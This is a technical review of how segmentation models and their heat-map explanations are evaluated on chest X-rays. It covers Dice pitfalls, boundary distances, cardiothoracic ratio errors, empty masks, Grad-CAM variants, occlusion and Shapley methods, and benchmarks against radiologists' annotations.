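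*Chest X-ray Pneumothorax Segmentation Using EfficientNet-B4 Transfer Learning in a U-Net Architecture* (2025) describes a model trained on SIIM-ACR and tested on a second dataset, PTX-498. Every image in PTX-498 shows a pneumothorax, so the test can't measure how often the model outlines one on an X-ray that has none.

There is even less public evidence on the outlines drawn by commercial tools. Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial system at hospitals in two countries, with CT as the standard for the findings, in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*. This kind of test shows whether the default threshold flags the right patients. A hospital that wants to rely on the outline should ask the vendor for Dice scores against independently drawn references, and for the agreement between the readers who drew them.

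### When readers start from an AI draft

The two physicians in *CheXmask* moved points on the model's outline where they thought it was wrong, instead of drawing their own outlines from scratch. This saves time, but any stretch of border they left alone counts as perfect agreement, even if they would have drawn it differently and merely found it acceptable.

In all five collections, the model agreed more closely with the second physician's heart outlines (0.945 to 0.979) than the first physician did (0.918 to 0.951). The most likely explanation is that the second physician made few changes to the draft, although the model may also happen to place the heart's edge where that physician does. The agreement between the two physicians is probably inflated too, because both started from the same draft.

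Reviewers can disagree about which masks contain errors even when Dice scores are nearly perfect. *AI-Generated Annotations Dataset for Diverse Cancer Radiology Collections* (2023) compared AI masks on PET/CT scans with a radiologist's corrected versions and reported Dice scores of 1.00 for lungs and 0.97 for lung tumours. The radiologist and a second, non-expert reviewer both found that most of the 77 cases needed no changes, but they disagreed about which ones.

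Some reference masks are made without a human reader. Li, Dapamede and colleagues report a Dice of up to 0.961 for hearts, but they produced the reference masks with the *CheXmask* method, so the score measures how closely one model's masks match another's. Chapagai and colleagues ran the *CheXmask* model and matched the published masks with an average Dice of at least 0.995. This confirms that they had set up the software correctly, but does not show whether a radiologist would accept the outlines.

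Researchers can measure how much the drafts inflate the model's Dice score by having readers outline some of the images from scratch. If the model scores 0.97 against the corrected drafts and 0.93 against the new outlines, the drafts added roughly 0.04.

### What an overlap score leaves out

The Dice score depends on how many pixels are wrong but not on where they are. A lung mask that is slightly too tight all the way around can have the same Dice score as one that is exact except for a missing lower corner, where fluid tends to collect. Gaggion and colleagues found their largest errors along the lower lungs and the heart, where the physicians also found the borders blurry.

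A boundary distance reveals the missing corner. Software measures the distance from each point on the mask's outline to the nearest point on the reference outline, then from each point on the reference outline to the nearest point on the mask's. The largest of these distances is the Hausdorff distance. Because one stray pixel can determine it, many researchers report the 95th percentile instead, as *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data* (2025) does. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) recommends this version for references that contain outliers. However, the 95th percentile may not reflect a real error confined to less than 5% of the outline.

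In the *CheXmask* test, the lung masks with the lowest average Dice score, 0.949, had a 95th-percentile distance of 30, apparently in pixels on an image 1,024 pixels wide. That is about 3% of the image's width, a larger error than a reader might expect from the Dice score.

Per-lesion detection measures how many lesions the tool finds, and a high Dice score can hide a missed one. Suppose a patient has a pocket of air of 4,000 pixels on one side and another of 200 pixels on the other, and the mask covers the first perfectly but misses the second. Dice is 8,000 ÷ 8,200, or 0.98, yet the tool has found only one of two pneumothoraces. Counting lesions requires a rule for when one has been found. *SegHeD+* (2024), on multiple sclerosis lesions in brain MRI, requires a detection to cover at least 10% of the reference lesion and also sets an upper limit. A loose rule counts a mask that barely touches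 the lesion as a success, so researchers also need to report Dice or a boundary distance.

For some targets, one point matters more than the whole shape. A feeding tube should end in the stomach, so the clinician needs to locate its tip. *Clinical and Economic Evaluation of a Real-Time Chest X-Ray Computer-Aided Detection System* reports a Dice of 0.665 for feeding-tube masks at the hospital's main site in Taipei and 0.646 at another branch. The average error in tip position was 1.64 cm at the main site and 2.83 cm at the branch. Someone who saw only the Dice scores would conclude that the tool worked about equally well at both sites.

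### From the outline to the heart measurement

For an enlarged heart, the clinician mainly needs the cardiothoracic ratio. Thiam, Kloth and colleagues (2024) compute it in *Segmentation-based cardiomegaly detection based on semi-supervised estimation of cardiothoracic ratio* from the widths of two rectangles, one around the heart mask and one around the lung masks. They count a heart as enlarged only if the ratio is above a cut-off, usually 0.50. If the chest is 300 pixels wide and the heart 150, the ratio is 0.50 and the heart is normal. If the heart mask is 9 pixels too wide, the ratio becomes 0.53 and the same heart counts as enlarged.

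This error would hardly lower the Dice score. A mask that stretches the heart sideways by 6% includes the whole reference and 6% more, so Dice is 2 ÷ 2.06, or 0.97. That is higher than the agreement between the two *CheXmask* physicians in any collection.

Errors in the heart and chest widths can also cancel out or add up. If the tool's chest width is 318 pixels, the ratio returns to 0.50, but if it is 291 pixels, the ratio rises to 0.55. A test should therefore report the error in the ratio itself and the number of patients this error moves across the cut-off. Gaggion and colleagues advise anyone who computes the ratio from their masks to check it against manual measurements.

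A rectangle drawn around the mask depends on its outermost pixels, so a few stray ones can make the heart seem wider than it is. *Designing a computer-assisted diagnosis system for cardiomegaly detection and radiology report generation* reduces this risk by measuring the mask's width in every row and taking the 95th percentile instead of the maximum. The researchers also excluded images in which either width was zero, because segmentation had probably failed. A test of a clinical tool should count those images as failures.

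Manual measurement is not a fixed standard either. Belde, Kettner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and comparison of measurement methods for determining the cardiothoracic ratio*, found eight published ways to measure the ratio on adult chest X-rays. Readers and software should use the same method and cut-off. A heart with a ratio of 0.53 is enlarged under the usual cut-off but normal in the X-rays from Ulm that Thiam and colleagues used for testing, where the cut-off was 0.55.

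### X-rays without the finding

Most patients who have a chest X-ray don't have a pneumothorax, so the reference mask for them is empty. If the model's mask is also empty, Dice is 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. If the model's mask contains even one pixel, Dice is 0, the same as for a mask that covers half the chest.

Some scoring software assigns a Dice of 1 when both the model's mask and the radiologist's are empty, which can make a useless model look good. In a set of 100 X-rays, 22 of them with a pneumothorax (about the proportion in SIIM-ACR), a model that never marks anything scores 1 on 78 images and 0 on 22, for an average of 0.78. A second model with a Dice of 0.65 on all 22 pneumothoraces and no false alarms averages 0.92. If the second model also raises 14 false alarms, its average drops to 0.78, the same as the model that marks nothing.

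Measures that count correct background pixels can give a high score to a mask that misses the finding entirely. When a pneumothorax covers 0.8% of the image, an empty mask labels 99.2% of the pixels correctly. *USE-Evaluator* (2022) warns against such measures for small targets and recommends checking separately whether the model recognises images whose reference mask is empty.

*LUCQUE* (2026), a lung cancer screening dataset, compares CT readers separately on whether they found the same nodules and how closely their outlines match. Scans in which neither reading has a nodule above a minimum size count as true negatives, and the researchers compute Dice only for nodules that both readings found. This is clearer than a single average, but it biases Dice in favor of tools that miss the hardest nodules, because missed nodules are left out of the score.

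The Taipei study shows how large this bias can be. The system that draws boxes found only 41% of the small pneumothoraces, while the one that draws masks found 83%, yet their Dice scores on small pneumothoraces were similar, at 0.574 and 0.558. Counting each missed case as 0 would reduce the scores to about 0.23 and 0.46. However, about four in ten of the second system's alarms in the test set were false. A clinician choosing between the systems needs to know the share of pneumothoraces found and the false alarms as well as the Dice.

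### Results for different groups of patients

An average can hide poor results for some patients. Gaggion and colleagues used an automatic quality score to compare patient groups because they had readers' outlines for only 250 images. Scores were lower for AP images, which often come from patients too ill to stand, than for PA images, and slightly lower for women than for men. In the one collection that included children, scores were lower for patients under 18, who were absent from the training data. The automatic score is only an estimate, but it can help identify which groups need testing against readers' outlines.

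For pneumothorax, the most important comparison is between patients with and without a chest tube. In the balanced sample that Li, Dapamede and colleagues used for classification, 74% of patients with a pneumothorax had a chest tube, compared with 11% of those without a pneumothorax. They compared small pneumothoraces with and without a tube and concluded that the models use tubes as a shortcut for classification, but that this shortcut fails for precise segmentation.

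However, their segmentation test included only patients with a pneumothorax, so it can't show whether a drain leads a model to draw a mask in a patient whose lung has already re-expanded. A developer could test this on X-rays with a drain but no remaining pneumothorax, where the correct mask is empty.

Good scores in every group would show that the model's masks were accurate for the patients tested, but not what the model relied on to draw them. A model that depends partly on the chest drain could draw the same masks as one that follows the edge of the lung.

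## How a heat map for a segmentation is computed

A heat map is meant to show whether two models that produce the same mask rely on different parts of the image. Software estimates how much a model's output depends on each part, either from the network's internal calculations or by hiding parts of the image and running the model again.

### One score for many pixels

A classifier gives one score per finding to explain, but a segmentation model gives one value per pixel, or 262,144 values for a 512 by 512 image. Nobody could read a separate heat map for each value, so developers usually choose a region, combine its values into one score and explain that score.

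Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, use the mean probability inside the region:

region score = (sum of the probabilities in M) ÷ (number of pixels in M)

The region score is the average probability over M, the set of pixels to explain, which is usually the mask. If a mask has four pixels with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, its region score is 3.0 ÷ 4, or 0.75. If someone then paints the chest drain out of the image and runs the model again, the same four pixels might have probabilities of 0.60, 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20. The region score would fall to 0.40, so the drain contributed 0.35 to the original score.

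M has to stay the same in both runs. Only two of the four pixels are still above 0.5 after the edit, and their mean is 0.575, so a score computed on the new, smaller mask would understate the loss by about half.

In *Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping*, Vinogradova, Dibrov and Myers (2020) instead add up logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. A logit can still change substantially when the probability has almost levelled off. For example, when a logit falls from 8 to 5, the probability only falls from 0.9997 to 0.993. But the sum grows with the size of the mask, so it can't be compared between a large pneumothorax and a small one.

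### Gradient methods

Many medical segmentation models are U-Nets. The first half of a U-Net, the encoder, shrinks the image step by step to a small grid called the bottleneck. The second half, the decoder, enlarges it again to a full-size mask. Each layer produces a stack of feature maps. A feature map is a grid of values, called activations, that show how strongly a learned pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle, is present at each place.

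For every activation, software can compute a gradient, which is the rate at which the score would change if that activation rose slightly. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced for classifiers in 2017, turns these gradients into a heat map in two steps:

- weight of a feature map = average of the gradients over all its cells
- heat map = sum of (weight × feature map) over all feature maps, with negative values set to 0

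Vinogradova and colleagues adapted Grad-CAM to segmentation by replacing the classifier's score with the sum of the logits in a region, M, and called the result Seg-Grad-CAM. M can be a single pixel, one object or the whole image. They tried it on street scenes, and the heat map for "sky" was brightest over a tree. They suggest that trees may help the model recognise sky, which is plausible, but they didn't test this by altering the tree.

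The averaging step causes trouble, as a feature map with only two cells shows. Both cells have an activation of 1.

| Gradients of the two cells | Heat map after averaging | Heat map from elementwise multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| +1 and −1 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| +1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0 |

In the first row, one cell supports the mask and the other counts against it. The gradients average to 0, so the feature map gets a weight of 0 and the heat map is blank. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient (elementwise multiplication) instead gives +1 and −1. Setting the negative value to 0 leaves the first cell highlighted.

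The second row is more misleading than a blank map, which a clinician would notice. Averaging makes the second cell as bright as the first, even though the second cell has no influence on the score. *HiResCAM* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) reports errors of this kind in a classifier for chest CT. For two lung abnormalities, Grad-CAM made it look as if the model had relied on the heart and the body wall, while the elementwise map from the same model and scan highlighted the lungs.

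The error matters even more for segmentation, where the region to explain may be small. In *Seg-XRes-CAM*, Hasany, Petitjean and Mériaudeau (2023) point out that the top left corner of an image is unlikely to affect a region at the bottom right, yet Seg-Grad-CAM gives both the same weight. Vinogradova and colleagues had already noted that their maps can extend beyond the part of the image the model can use for the chosen pixel.

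Seg-XRes-CAM applies the elementwise product to segmentation and lets the user pool the gradients over windows of different sizes. A one-cell window gives the elementwise map, and averaging over a window as large as the feature map gives the same map as Seg-Grad-CAM. Users can take the largest gradient in each window instead of the average. In the first row of the table, taking the largest gradient over a two-cell window would give both cells a weight of +1, including the one that counts against the mask. Hasany and colleagues still found the largest-gradient maps more reliable on their sample images. These maps covered more of the image and were more likely to include enough of it for the model to draw the same region again.

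Rheude, Wirtz and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging CAM Algorithms for Explaining Medical Semantic Segmentation*, developed Seg-HiRes-Grad CAM at about the same time. It uses the elementwise product without pooling. They compared it with Seg-Grad-CAM on street scenes, kidney CT and panoramic dental X-rays. For a wisdom tooth, the Seg-HiRes-Grad CAM map was bright around the tooth, while they could not interpret the Seg-Grad-CAM map. They judged the maps by eye and preferred those that stayed close to the segmented structure, which is a test of plausibility.

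The case for elementwise maps is weaker in segmentation than in classification. Draelos and Carin proved that their map highlights only locations that raised the score, but the proof requires a network that ends in one fully connected layer, with the heat map taken just before it. The score is then a sum of activations times weights, plus a constant, so each product is a location's actual contribution. In a U-Net, the decoder lies between the bottleneck and the mask. The gradient at the bottleneck describes the effect of a very small change, and removing an entire drain could have quite a different effect. A heat map taken at the bottleneck also misses the detail that skip connections carry straight from the encoder to the decoder.

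Rheude and colleagues add that wrongly segmented pixels make the heat map harder to explain. This is a problem for clinicians, who mostly want an explanation when they think the mask is wrong.

### Hiding part of the image

Intervention methods don't need access to the network's internal values. The simplest is occlusion. The software covers one patch of the image at a time, runs the model again and records how far the region score falls. The drops for all the patches form the heat map. A grid of 14 by 14 patches takes 196 runs, plus one on the original image.

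Occlusion results are easy to interpret because each value is measured by running the model on an altered image. But the patches must be fairly large to limit the number of runs, and Sakib and colleagues warn that fixed grids can miss thin structures. On an X-ray 1,024 pixels wide, each of the 14 columns would be 73 pixels wide, and a small pneumothorax may be a much thinner rim of air.

Hiding one thing at a time can also miss a dependence altogether. Suppose a model can find a pneumothorax from either the edge of the lung or the drain, and the region score is 0.7 if at least one of them is visible and 0.1 if neither is. Hiding either one alone leaves the score at 0.7, so occlusion gives both a value of 0.

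Shapley values solve this problem by averaging each part's contribution over the orders in which the parts could appear. If the drain appears first, it raises the score from 0.1 to 0.7, a gain of 0.6. If it appears second, it adds nothing. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.3. The edge also gets 0.3, and the two values add up to the full difference of 0.6.

The disadvantage is the number of runs. Two parts have four combinations of hidden and visible, while 20 parts have more than a million. KernelSHAP, a widely used approximation, runs a sample of the combinations and fits a simple additive formula to the results. *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (Brioso, Sichili and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a model that outlines lymph nodes and the spleen on whole-body CT. The team used 1,000 runs per case when each part was an organ and 2,000 when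 they divided the scan into several hundred blocks. One explanation took about an hour with organs and up to two and a half hours with blocks, even though the software reused earlier results for unchanged areas. Nine organs, which was about the usual number, have only 512 combinations, so running all of them would have taken fewer runs than sampling 1,000.

A chest X-ray is a single image and each run is much faster. At 0.05 seconds per run, 2,000 runs would still take 100 seconds, about as long as the one or two minutes that Rueckel and colleagues estimated for reading the X-ray. Gradient methods need only one forward and one backward pass through the network, so they suit a heat map that has to appear with every image. Intervention methods are more realistic for a developer's checks, or when a radiologist asks about a particular case.

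Alzubaidi, Ammar and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-CLIP*, speed up occlusion by hiding only areas that a second model, trained on images and text, selects as anatomically relevant. They report up to 60% less running time and a 44.6% improvement in Dice for occlusion maps of abdominal organs. In a chest X-ray tool, however, this method could miss shortcuts. If the second model selects only the lungs, the software never tests a text marker in the corner of the image, and shortcuts are often found in such places.

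### Choices that change the picture

A developer can produce very different heat maps for the same mask, without changing the model, just by choosing a different layer. Vinogradova and colleagues found that maps from early layers showed edges and that maps from the bottleneck were the most informative. After the bottleneck, the maps looked more like the mask as the layers approached the output. *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations* (2025), which concerns cracks in materials, also reports that maps from a U-Net's final decoder layers were uninformative. Its method uses maps from nine levels of the network instead.

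The heat map also depends on which region M covers. If a patient has two pneumothorax pockets, of 4,000 and 200 pixels, and M covers both, the larger pocket supplies 95% of the pixels in the region score, and the heat map shows almost nothing about the smaller one. *Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation* (2024) describes maps that explain one lesion at a time on brain MRI. A chest X-ray tool could do the same for each pocket.

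When the mask is empty, there are no pixels to average and the region score is undefined, so someone has to choose a region by hand. For example, a radiologist who suspects air at the top of the left lung could mark that area to see what lowered the model's score there. Seg-Grad-CAM accepts any set of pixels, but its standard map shows only positive influence, and finding what lowered the score requires the negative values too.

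The way the software combines the region's values can even reverse the heat map. Brioso and colleagues compared four scores. Three reward agreement with the original mask, and their maps looked similar. The fourth penalises pixels that join the mask only after the software has hidden something, and its map for whole organs looked roughly like the reverse of the others.

Intervention methods also need a value to replace the hidden pixels. Sakib and colleagues use a mean value, and Brioso and colleagues use the CT value for air. Air looks dark on a chest X-ray, so a patch of it over healthy lung might resemble a pneumothorax, while a grey patch from a mean value might resemble fluid or infection. The change in the score then partly reflects the model's response to the patch. Brioso and colleagues suggest filling the gap with realistic tissue in future work. Until then, a developer can repeat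 the test with two different fills to see whether the result holds.

The colour scale may be the easiest of these choices to overlook. *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, a study of a pneumonia classifier, describes a common procedure in which the software rescales each map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. If hiding the most important patch lowers the region score by 0.35 in one patient and by 0.01 in another, both maps have an equally bright red spot, and the clinician can't tell that the patch had almost no effect in the second patient. Printing the largest drop beside the map would fix this and would suit the radiographers who wanted a number with their heat maps.

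Enlarging the map to fit the X-ray also hides how coarse it is. Before enlargement, the map in *XAI-Guided Analysis of Residual Networks for Interpretable Pneumonia Detection* (2025), another study of a chest X-ray classifier, has only 7 by 7 values. Segmentation networks can produce finer maps. A U-Net that halves a 512-pixel image four times has a bottleneck of 32 by 32, so each value covers 16 by 16 pixels. Rheude and colleagues found that their method fails when the deepest feature map is very small, which happens when developers shrink the images to save memory.

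### When the heat map repeats the mask

The mask already shows the radiologist where the model found the pneumothorax, so a bright area over it on the heat map adds little, however reassuring it looks. In *Influence based explainability of brain tumors segmentation in multimodal Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, Torda, Ciardiello and colleagues (2024) even call such maps "fundamentally redundant once the segmentation map is known". They also note that a bright area may represent either the object or its surroundings.

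For some heat maps, the repetition follows from the mathematics. In many segmentation networks, the last step computes each pixel's logit from the final feature maps at that same pixel:

logit = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + b

Here A₁, A₂, … are the activations at the pixel, the w values are fixed weights, and b is a constant. If a developer applies Seg-Grad-CAM to these final feature maps, the gradient of the summed logits with respect to the first map is w₁ at every pixel in M and 0 elsewhere. Its average over the image is w₁ multiplied by the share of the image that M covers. The other weights shrink by the same factor, so the weighted sum of the feature maps is the logit without b, scaled down by that factor. After the software removes the negative values and rescales the colours, the clinician sees the model's own scores before thresholding.

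The elementwise version doesn't help at this layer. It gives the same values inside M and exactly 0 outside, so it can't highlight a drain beyond the edge of the mask.

*Improved Segmentation of Polyps and Visual Explainability Analysis* (2025) comes close to this case. It sums the logits inside the predicted mask and takes the gradients of that sum at the final decoder feature maps. The paper presents the map's focus on what contributed to the polyp "rather than background artifacts" as an advantage. But a method that can't highlight background artefacts can't show when the model relies on them.

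A high hit rate is weak evidence for the same reason. In *PEFT-MedSAM* (2026), Grad-CAM maps from a U-Net's decoder had their highest point inside the skin lesion in 510 of 519 images (98%). The paper presents this as evidence that the model attends to the lesion and not to hair or ruler marks, but it could also mean that the masks were good and the heat maps resembled them. A quick check would be to compute the same hit rate for the model's probability map. If that is also about 98%, the hit rate doesn't show that the heat map adds anything to the probability map.

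To check whether the model depends on pixels outside the mask, a developer can hide whole objects, such as the drain, the ribs, the opposite lung and any text marker, and record how much the region score drops each time. Brioso and colleagues found an advantage in hiding organs, although regular blocks scored better on their numerical tests, partly because some blocks contained the target. Hiding the target destroys the mask, but a clinician learns little from this about what else the model used.

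One sentence may convey the result without a picture. For example, "Without the drain, the mean probability in this mask falls from 0.75 to 0.40" is short enough to read during routine work, and a radiologist can act on it by re-examining the edge of the lung.

Dependence on the surroundings isn't always a fault. A model may use the ribs to locate the top of the lung, and radiologists compare the two sides of the chest. Sakib and colleagues treat strong sensitivity to pixels outside the target as undesirable, but for a chest X-ray, the judgement should depend on which surrounding structure or device the model relies on. It is a warning if the mask disappears when the drain is removed, but some loss of confidence may be reasonable when the surrounding ribs are removed.

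### Heat maps for chest X-ray segmentation models

Published examples for chest X-rays are hard to find. One is *A deep learning based dual encoder–decoder framework for anatomical structure segmentation* (Ullah, Ali and colleagues, 2023), which presents a model that outlines the lungs, heart and collarbones. The paper shows heat maps for the lungs from this model and two others, U-Net and LinkNet. It also evaluates the model's masks on several image collections and reports, for example, a Dice score of 0.976 for the lungs in one of them.

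They compared these heat maps only by eye. The U-Net map had stray bright areas near the bottom of the right lung, and the LinkNet map was fainter over the left lung than their own model's map. They report no hit rate or overlap for the maps, and no test in which they hid part of an X-ray and ran the model again.

The formula Ullah and colleagues use also limits what their maps can show. It multiplies the last feature maps by the weights of the final layer and adds them up. If those feature maps feed directly into that layer, the result is the lung logit without its constant. The stray areas in the U-Net map would then be places where U-Net gave a high score for "lung". Such a map helps compare the networks' outputs, but it doesn't explain why U-Net made the mistake.

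In other papers that combine chest X-rays, segmentation and heat maps, the heat map explains a classifier rather than the segmentation. In *Are Data Augmentation and Segmentation Always Necessary?* (2026), a U-Net cuts out the lungs and Grad-CAM explains the COVID-19 classifier that follows. *IHRAS*, a system that writes draft reports, uses segmentation to describe a classifier's heat map in anatomical terms. The study of the pneumonia classifier used lung masks to check how much of each heat map fell inside the lungs. A vendor could truthfully describe any of these designs as "segmentation with explainable AI", so a hospital should ask which model's output the heat map explains.

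### Models with a built-in explanation

Developers can build the explanation into the model instead of adding a heat map afterwards. A concept-based model first scores features that people can name, such as "visible lung edge" or "no lung markings beyond the edge", and computes its output from those scores. A prototype-based model compares parts of the image with typical examples from its training data. Alzubaidi and colleagues cite a review by Hou and colleagues that covers more than 200 studies of self-explaining AI for medical images, but its scope is much wider than segmentation. *EU-Nets* (2025) adds to U-Nets an explanation module that draws on several levels of the decoder, but the result is still a heat map. Some related methods work on models that have already been trained. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection* (2023) explains what a model detects in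 an area as well as which parts of the image it uses, and Torda and colleagues find the training scans that most influenced a brain tumour mask. For a pneumothorax tool, a label such as "drain" could clarify which feature in a bright patch the model used, provided that the concept score responds to drains and the mask depends on that score.

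## Comparing heat maps with radiologists' annotations

The most common way to evaluate a heat map is to compare it with the area a radiologist marked on the same X-ray. The main comparisons on chest X-rays tested classifiers and, in one case, an image generator, not segmentation models. They are still relevant to segmentation tools because much of what can distort the agreement scores does not depend on the type of model.

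### From a heat map to a score

The software enlarges the heat map, rescales it to run from 0 to 1, and keeps the pixels above a threshold. Some researchers fix the threshold at 0.5, while others use Otsu's method, which picks the value that best separates the map's bright pixels from its dark ones.

If the reference annotation is an outline, researchers can directly compute the IoU between it and the remaining region. If it is a box, they first draw a box around the region, usually around its largest connected patch. They then report either the average IoU or the share of cases that reach a minimum IoU, such as 0.1. That minimum is lenient, since two boxes of equal size reach it once they share about 18% of their area.

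The hit rate depends only on the heat map's highest point. Every heat map has a highest point, even if the patient doesn't have the finding, so researchers compute hit rates only on X-rays that show the finding. The hit rate therefore doesn't measure false alarms.

### Results by finding on CheXlocalize

Saporta and colleagues published the founding benchmark, CheXlocalize, in 2022. They trained classifiers on a large collection of chest X-rays from Stanford and tested seven heat map methods, including Grad-CAM and occlusion, on 668 X-rays from 500 other patients. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines for ten findings (nine abnormalities, and support devices such as tubes and pacemakers). Three other radiologists outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. Their score against the reference outlines is the human benchmark.

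Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its IoU was on average 24% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate 29% lower. These results came from heat maps averaged over many trained networks. Maps from a single network had a lower IoU for all ten findings, so a product that runs only one network could do worse than these results.

The averages hide large differences between findings. Grad-CAM's IoU for lung lesions was 76% below the radiologists', and its hit rate was 66% below. The classifier was excellent at detecting support devices (AUROC 0.969), but the heat map's highest point fell on the device in only 36% of cases. For consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material) and atelectasis (partly collapsed lung), Grad-CAM had a significantly higher IoU than the radiologists.

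The size of the radiologists' outlines may partly explain this last result. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, found that the second group's outlines were typically 68% as large as the first group's. An outline of that size has an IoU of at most 0.68, even if it lies entirely inside the reference outline, whereas a broad heat map can cover more of a spread-out finding. Grad-CAM did not significantly outperform the radiologists on any of the ten findings when measured by hit rate, which doesn't depend on the extent of the marked area.

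Saporta and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM's IoU was higher for large findings and lower for long, thin ones and for those that filled little of the smallest rectangle around them. They suspect that the coarseness of the maps is the cause. Their Grad-CAM maps had 14 by 14 values, and the X-rays were usually about 2,000 pixels wide, so each value covered a block about 143 pixels wide. A round nodule 100 pixels across that lay within one block would fill only 38% of it, so a heat map that marked only that block would have an IoU of 0.38.

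This is a problem for pneumothorax, which often appears as a thin rim of air. But the benchmark provides little direct evidence about pneumothorax, because its test set had only 11 positive examples.

In *Beyond Diagnosis*, Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2025) used the nine abnormalities to test general AI models that accept images and text. They laid an 8-by-8 grid over each X-ray, told the model which abnormality was present and asked which cell showed it most prominently. The average hit rate was 49.7% for GPT-5 and 39.1% for the older GPT-4. On the same nine abnormalities, the radiologists had scored 80.1% and Grad-CAM 59.9%. Picking a cell at random would score 11.9%.

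GPT-4 was nevertheless better than GPT-5 at locating an enlarged heart, with a hit rate of 89.1% against 72.0%. Gosai and colleagues found that GPT-4 consistently chose cells near the centre of the image, where the heart usually is. It also tended to choose a central cell, often over the heart, when locating fluid in the lungs, and did worse than GPT-5 on that task. A high hit rate for an enlarged heart therefore doesn't show that a model has located the heart in the particular image.

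### Scores that depend on position

Qiu tested heat maps for this problem with a position control. The software turns the heat map into a box, then moves the box, without resizing it, to a shifted position, a random position and the centre of the image. The heat map has to do better than whichever of the three works best for that finding. This kind of control is standard for photographs, but Qiu knew of no earlier chest X-ray study that reported one.

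The first test used ChestX-ray14, a public collection in which radiologists drew 984 boxes around eight kinds of finding. Qiu compared Grad-CAM with class activation mapping, an older method that multiplies a classifier's last feature maps by its weights for the finding and adds up the results. When success required an IoU of at least 0.1, class activation mapping succeeded in 48% of cases, averaged over the eight findings, compared with 37% for its position control. Boxes of the right size in a fixed or random place could account for about three quarters of the score.

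The position control scored perfectly for cardiomegaly on a second measure, which counts a success if at least a tenth of the predicted box lies inside the annotation. A fixed box succeeds at this threshold because the heart is in much the same place in every patient. Qiu therefore excluded cardiomegaly and counted how many of the other seven findings each method located significantly better than its control in all three training runs. The count was two to four, depending on the method, the network and the measure.

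Qiu then repeated the test on CheXlocalize, where the second group of radiologists could also take it. The table gives the number of findings on which each beat its own position control. The ChestX-ray14 results are for DenseNet-121, one of the three networks tested. The totals differ because Qiu dropped any finding on which the control was nearly perfect.

| Who or what located the finding | ChestX-ray14, share of box | ChestX-ray14, IoU | CheXlocalize, share of box | CheXlocalize, IoU |
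|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class activation mapping | 2 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 10 |
| Radiologists | No second group | No second group | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The radiologists' results show that the test can be passed, but 7 of 8 is the most favourable figure. When Qiu swapped the two groups and scored the first against the second, the result fell to 4 of 8. The first group drew larger outlines, and a larger box is more likely to overlap the finding even after the software moves it. When the boxes were drawn another way, the radiologists beat the control on 4 or 5 of 7 findings. They did better than the heat maps in every version, but the margin varied widely. They also had an advantage because Qiu scored them only on findings that both groups had marked.

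Heat maps can contain real information about location even when their success rate is low. Grad-CAM located only 13% of the nodules in ChestX-ray14, but whenever exactly one of the two boxes succeeded, it was Grad-CAM's and not the control's. Each training run had only 7 to 10 such cases, so the evidence is thin, but it points the opposite way from the cardiomegaly result. A hospital that saw only the two success rates would conclude that the tool is good at finding enlarged hearts and useless for nodules, even though the cardiomegaly rate is not evidence either way about whether the tool can locate the heart.

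Qiu's paper is a single-author preprint, and its exact counts may change as other groups test more models. The control is simple and needs no new annotations, so a developer can add it to any existing comparison. For a heat map that explains a mask, it would also help to move the mask in the same way. Some heat maps largely repeat the mask. When that happens, both will beat the control on the same X-rays, and the heat map's result will show only that the mask was in the right place.

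### Thresholds and boxes

The score depends on more than position. The next table shows Qiu's results for the same heat maps at different thresholds. The second column gives the median size of the predicted box relative to the radiologist's box, and the remaining columns give the share of the 984 boxes that reached each minimum IoU.

| Method and threshold | Relative size | IoU of at least 0.1 | IoU of at least 0.25 | IoU of at least 0.5 |
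|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class activation mapping, 0.50 | 5.92 | 52.7% | 30.5% | 14.1% |
| Class activation mapping, 0.75 | 1.45 | 58.6% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Grad-CAM, 0.50 | 2.80 | 56.9% | 35.3% | 12.3% |
| Grad-CAM, 0.65 | 1.36 | 57.8% | 35.4% | 5.3% |

At the usual threshold of 0.50, class activation mapping typically produced a box 5.92 times as large as the radiologist's. Such a box can't have an IoU above 0.17, because even if it contains the radiologist's whole box, the overlap is only 1/5.92 of the combined area. That meets a minimum of 0.1 but not 0.25. The radiologists' boxes covered about 8% of the image, so a box 5.92 times as large would cover almost half of it, and a clinician would learn little from it.

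Raising the threshold to 0.75 shrinks the boxes, which improves the result at a minimum IoU of 0.1 but more than halves it at a minimum of 0.5. A likely reason is that the largest findings, such as an enlarged heart, need a large box to reach an IoU of 0.5. Choosing a different threshold or minimum IoU could therefore reverse the ranking of two methods.

Qiu found a reversal of this kind with PACE, a method the paper introduces. PACE multiplies the class activation map by a second map that shows where the X-ray looks unusual compared with 1,000 others. On CheXlocalize, with a minimum IoU of 0.1, PACE was 5.6 percentage points worse than class activation mapping when both used a threshold of 0.50. When Qiu adjusted the thresholds so that the boxes were similar in size, PACE was 1.3 points better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

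The rule for drawing the box can also affect the results. If a patient has fluid on both sides of the chest and the heat map highlights both, a box around the largest patch covers one side, while a box around all the patches also covers the heart between them. Changing this rule changed the success rates of class activation mapping and Grad-CAM by about two percentage points at most, because their maps usually form one broad patch. It lowered the success rate of PACE, which produces several separate patches, by almost 22 points, from 64% to 42%. Researchers who test only broad, blurry heat maps could easily conclude that the rule is unimportant.

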